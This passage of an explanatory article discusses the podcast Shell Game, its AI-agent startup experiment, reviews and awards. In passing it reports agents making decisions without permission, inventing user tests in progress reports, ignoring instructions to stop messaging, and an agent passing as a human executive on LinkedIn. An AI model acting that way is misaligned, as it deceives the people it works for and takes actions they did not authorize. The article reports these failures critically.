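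Bohacek also thinks she was taking advantage of them. He blames three weaknesses in the models, which have no sense of time, don't learn from experience and lack a stable sense of self. Keeping notes in a memory document doesn't change the model itself. The first two weaknesses clearly affected Julia's supervision, since Megan mixed up dates and repeated her mistakes. But Julia's intentions are a guess, and Ratliff was secretly directing her boss for much of the internship, so the internship wasn't a clean test of management by AI.

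Julia told Kyle, the chief executive, that her colleagues were kind and that she felt less judged than she would have by humans. This may have been partly politeness to her boss, since she still hoped to be kept on. Her complaints in the same interview about messy onboarding and a lack of structure are easier to believe.

### Kyle on LinkedIn

Ratliff told the agents to create their own LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn, which doesn't allow bots, soon banned all of them except Kyle, who was very good at posting about startup life. Kyle wrote in one post that hiring is easy but keeping people is hard, and in another that hiring is hard. Each post included a couple of paragraphs of advice, and some ended with a question to draw replies. Kyle gained more than 300 connections, and Ratliff thinks most but not all of them knew that Kyle was an AI.

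LinkedIn's marketing department had heard *Shell Game* and invited Ratliff to talk about AI agents. The staff were fans of Kyle, so they invited the agent too. Ratliff and Kyle spoke by video to LinkedIn employees, more than 500 by Ratliff's estimate. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day.

Ratliff is the only source for LinkedIn's reasoning. He says the company objected to "inauthentic engagement". He denies that Kyle tricked LinkedIn and argues that the platform wasn't authentic to begin with, because he guesses that half its users already have AI write their posts. His criticism of LinkedIn is fair, but a person who posts AI-written text can still be held responsible for it, and some of Kyle's connections thought they had met a human chief executive. Ratliff partly concedes this, saying that he doesn't care about LinkedIn posts but that people who do may feel about Kyle's much as he feels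 about AI-written journalism.

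## What critics said and how far the findings reach

Most critics liked *Shell Game*, largely because Ratliff experimented with AI instead of theorizing about it. In Podcast Review's *Shell Game Unpacks AI with Humor and Humanity*, Chloe Walker found it refreshing that season one didn't speculate about whether AI would destroy the world. Walker also enjoyed the technical detail, such as how long the clone waits before speaking, and thought Ratliff listened to its calls with an almost fatherly fondness.

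Worth magazine's reviewer compared season one to a George Carlin routine that is funny until the drive home. The reviewer liked the restrained production, which lets the calls run long, and kept thinking about the one in which a friend feared that Ratliff was having a breakdown. The reviewer also wrote that the clone fooled therapists, and worried that friends may one day be unable to tell a voice agent from the real person. Walker heard the same episodes but thought that almost everyone who knew Ratliff quickly noticed something was off. The recordings mostly support Walker, since even the human therapist became suspicious partway through the session.

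Other reviews were more mixed. Vulture's *The Best Podcasts of 2024 (So Far)* (2024) included season one but called it "a little shaggy and uneven at times". It still found Ratliff's exploits compelling as one person's attempt to regain some control over a technology whose hype alienates ordinary people. A review on the site Mentally a Magpie praised the polish but objected that friends hadn't agreed to be experimented on. The reviewer was also unsure whether the podcast would have worked as well without the discomfort this caused. In the finale, Ratliff talks to his father's clone about his own childhood, and the reviewer thought the clone lacked humanity because nobody had given it any.

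The harshest comment came from an Apple Podcasts review, reproduced on Chartable and signed "NYC psychologist". The reviewer found the show thought-provoking but "hard to recommend", because Ratliff inadvertently revealed so much about his own psychology and relationships. This is a minority view, as Podnews gives the show an average of 4.8 out of 5 from 1,981 ratings on several podcast apps. However, people who dislike a podcast often stop listening without rating it.

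The show's description, which Podnews also carries, quotes *The New Yorker* ("riveting"), *The Verge* ("awesome") and *The Globe and Mail* ("slightly terrifying"). The show chose these quotations, and none of them includes a reason. A longer quotation from Vulture calls the podcast "a dry, funny plunge down the rabbit hole" that touches on something essential about how people spend their hours. It doesn't come from Vulture's 2024 entry, and probably refers to season two, which is about work.

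### Reviews of season two

In Podcast Review's *The Last Invention Concludes with Blind Optimism on AI*, Walker compared season two of *Shell Game* with *The Last Invention*, a podcast about the history of AI and the factions arguing over its future. She admired the early episodes of *The Last Invention* but found the later ones vague, and complained that its hosts did not challenge an AI enthusiast's optimism. She called *Shell Game* "a tonic" by comparison.

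Walker thought season two had a stronger story than season one, mainly because Kyle kept making decisions without permission. It also focused more on what people reveal about themselves when they deal with AI. One of her favorite segments was Ratliff and Kyle's session with a human business coach. She liked that Ratliff admitted he was frustrated with Kyle even though he knew the frustration made no sense.

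Radiolab called the show "smart, funny, and truly bizarre" while introducing season two's first episode to its own listeners, so this was closer to a recommendation than a review.

### Awards

Season two won an Online Journalism Award for topical reporting on artificial intelligence, in the class for micro newsrooms (McGregor, *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards*, 2026). The Online News Association (2026), which runs the awards, named the show a finalist before announcing the result on 3 September 2026. Its partner Aspen Digital (2026) says the category honors work that describes AI "clearly and accurately". Of the show's prizes, this one is the most relevant to its value as reporting, although journalism juries don't rerun experiments.

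*Shell Game* also won Best Tech Podcast at the 2026 awards run by Quill (2026), an agency that makes podcasts for brands. Listeners and a panel of judges chose the winners. According to Quill's press release, the judges were mostly companies in the podcast business, including one that Quill owns.

The show's other recognition at awards was in nominations:

- Season one was a 2025 nominee for technology podcasts at the Webby Awards, which honor work on the internet.
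- The Podcast Academy's *2026 Ambies Nominees* (2026) lists *Shell Game* for Best Knowledge, Science or Tech Podcast. According to The Podcast Academy's *Wisecrack Wins Podcast of the Year* (2026), Radiolab won.
- 103.5 KISS FM's *2026 iHeartPodcast Awards* (2026) lists it as a nominee for Best Science, which went to *Hidden Brain*. iHeart had co-produced season two.

Season one appeared on several lists of the year's best podcasts. Podcast Review's *The 10 Best Podcasts of 2024* (2024) ranked it fourth. Walker wrote the entry, so all three of that site's favorable verdicts come from one critic. Shure (2024) also included it in *The Atlantic*'s *The 20 Best Podcasts of 2024*.

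### Power over imitation humans

In *This is Law*, the third episode of season two, Ratliff confronts his control over every attribute and memory of his AI colleagues. He asks Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, how he should think about his power to create and manipulate human imposters.

The problem had begun when Ratliff cast his AI staff. According to Podcast Review, he wondered whether to aim for diversity, or whether it was wrong to create women and people of color who would be subordinate to him. He couldn't avoid the choice, even by making the whole staff white and male, because a voice and a name suggest a gender and often an ethnicity.

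Another question is why anyone would want a company without people. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that an AI ethicist had contrasted founders in the 1950s, who were considered successful for giving thousands of people jobs, with the billion-dollar company with one human, which is only about making a fortune. He didn't name the ethicist, who may well have been Véliz. Greenberg added that such a company concentrates power, since a thousand employees would at least have shared in the money.

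Ratliff agreed, and said he was most worried about the few companies that make the models. Thousands of startups sell products that add little to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and many would disappear if those companies launched the same products. Bohacek is more optimistic. He thinks AI could also help people organize politically or do things they couldn't do before, depending on how society governs it.

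Ratliff thinks it "a bit ridiculous" to worry much about whether current language models are conscious. He admits that his history biases him. In 2001 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky told him the singularity, a runaway leap in machine intelligence, was five years away. Ratliff also concedes that a forecast like this only has to come true once.

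Ratliff is more concerned about what controlling imitation humans does to the person in charge. Saying "please" to an agent treats it as human, which he calls a trap its designers have set. But someone who gives orders all day without saying "please" may develop a habit that carries over to people. Ratliff doesn't settle whether this happens. He found it easier to yell at his agents than he would at a colleague. This suggests that the usual restraint weakens with agents, but it doesn't show that he became ruder to people.

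Ratliff also asks why agents imitate people at all. He blames post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, and says companies make agents flattering and humanlike partly for commercial reasons. This is a reasonable challenge to AI companies, but some of it also applies to Ratliff, who named an agent Kyle Law and made it his co-founder.

### How much the prompts explain

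Ratliff gave his warning about unseen prompts after Greenberg said that AIs that talk to each other for hours can start discussing spirals and bliss in spiritual terms, and that nobody really understood why. Ratliff replied that any mention of being philosophical in the prompt would be enough to lead them to those topics eventually. He had prompted his own agents to be startup employees, and they kept to startup talk, although he had never let them run for more than about an hour.

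He said the same about Anthropic's experiment in which a model ran a vending machine. Anthropic hadn't released the full prompt, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the model's strange behavior was "a stage play" rather than its own tendency.

By this standard, much of season two is staged. Ratliff prompted the models to be people with jobs, so an agent that describes a weekend hike or denies being a bot is staying in character. These scenes show how a model behaves when told to play a human colleague, which is useful to know because companies sell agents for that purpose. They provide little evidence of how the same model behaves without that role.

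Behavior that went against instructions is better evidence. For example, the clone admitted to an insurance seller that it was an AI, and the agents kept sending messages about hiking after Ratliff told them to stop.

The hiking exchange might have resulted from how Ratliff set up the triggers, but Greenberg had a similar story from outside the show. While trying to book a table, he clicked a button without realizing that it belonged to a test version of an AI service. An agent then kept phoning a Thai restaurant for two days because he couldn't work out how to turn it off. Two anecdotes can't show how common it is for agents to be hard to stop, but the problem clearly wasn't limited to HurumoAI.

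The agents' false progress reports are harder to interpret. Employees are expected to have progress to report, so the role encouraged the agents to make some up, but Ratliff hadn't asked for invented user tests. He also thinks that how readily a model answers "I don't know" depends partly on its prompt. Someone would have to give the same model the same work with and without the role to separate the role's effect from the model's, a comparison that a narrative podcast has little reason to include.

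Editing adds further selection. Ratliff and his producer, Sophie Bridges, cut months of calls and messages down to eight episodes, and routine successes, such as an agent completing a spreadsheet, make poor audio. Walker liked how Kyle's unauthorized decisions gave the season a story, so there is reason to suspect that the episodes contain more of them than an ordinary week did. Ratliff is open about many of his interventions, including the messages he dictated for Megan, but nobody else can count how often the agents succeeded without the complete logs.

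### What a recording can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers, so it gives a success rate and researchers can run it again on the next model. *Shell Game* provides neither a success rate nor a repeatable test, but it includes the people who talk to the AI, whom most benchmarks leave out. A friend took the clone's muddled dates for signs of a mental breakdown, and a benchmark wouldn't have shown that reaction even if it had counted the dates as errors.

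Ratliff says this is partly why he records his agents. Language models will answer almost any question, and he thinks people, himself included, have a hard time dealing with something that seems so human but constantly makes things up. Listeners don't have to think of a reply, so they can more easily notice that the conversation isn't what it seems.

Ratliff argues that life is full of edge cases that nobody thought to test, and that his agents quickly went wrong when their prompts didn't cover one. He compares them with self-driving cars, which had the same trouble until companies spent billions of dollars fixing it. He now rides in Waymo's driverless taxis without concern, but nobody had put that kind of money or training into teaching a model to be a head of human resources.

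This plausibly explains why agents that could describe a job well did it badly. The comparison also suggests that the failures may be temporary, since the car companies largely solved their problem. But driving is a narrower task than running a department, and a car's mistakes are easier to detect.

The show's findings about the technology will probably become outdated sooner than its findings about people. Walker expected season one to feel old within years or even months, and Ratliff accepted that it might one day seem like an awkward artifact. But people's reactions may also change as they get used to AI voices on the phone.

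### Ratliff's view in February 2026

Greenberg asked Ratliff in February 2026 whether AI had recently reached a turning point. Ratliff thought it had in programming, and said that for someone who can't program, building an app with agents "starts to seem like magic". Fifteen years earlier, he could not start his magazine and software company until he met a programmer and designer.

He didn't see the same leap in AI employees, which he said had not fundamentally improved and still had no sense of time. Longer reasoning might help, but an agent at work can't think for 20 minutes before every remark. He explained that code either works or doesn't, so people can test at least parts of it, but checking whether a colleague has used good judgment is much harder.

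Ratliff had reservations about the coding boom too. He saw a gap between making an app for oneself and maintaining the large systems society depends on, and Greenberg agreed that projects with a million lines of code were an open question. Ratliff also thought people are bad at measuring their own efficiency, and that AI often solves problems they never had, such as an agent that phones restaurants for reservations when existing websites already make this easy.

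Ratliff's verdict on AI employees covers only the models he had used by then, not the much more capable ones that AI companies had released by late 2026. A newer model might well invent fewer user tests or keep better track of dates. Other faults came from the system around the model. A memory log that mixes an agent's guesses with real events could mislead a stronger model too, unless that model learned to treat its own notes as possibly wrong. Ratliff called the system "maybe almost obsolete".

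He also didn't think HurumoAI's failures ruled out Altman's one-person company. He thought one could appear within months, and pointed out that Instagram had fewer than 20 employees when Facebook bought it. He expected the founder to be a programmer with the right idea, who would use agents to write the software and wouldn't create an AI head of human resources.
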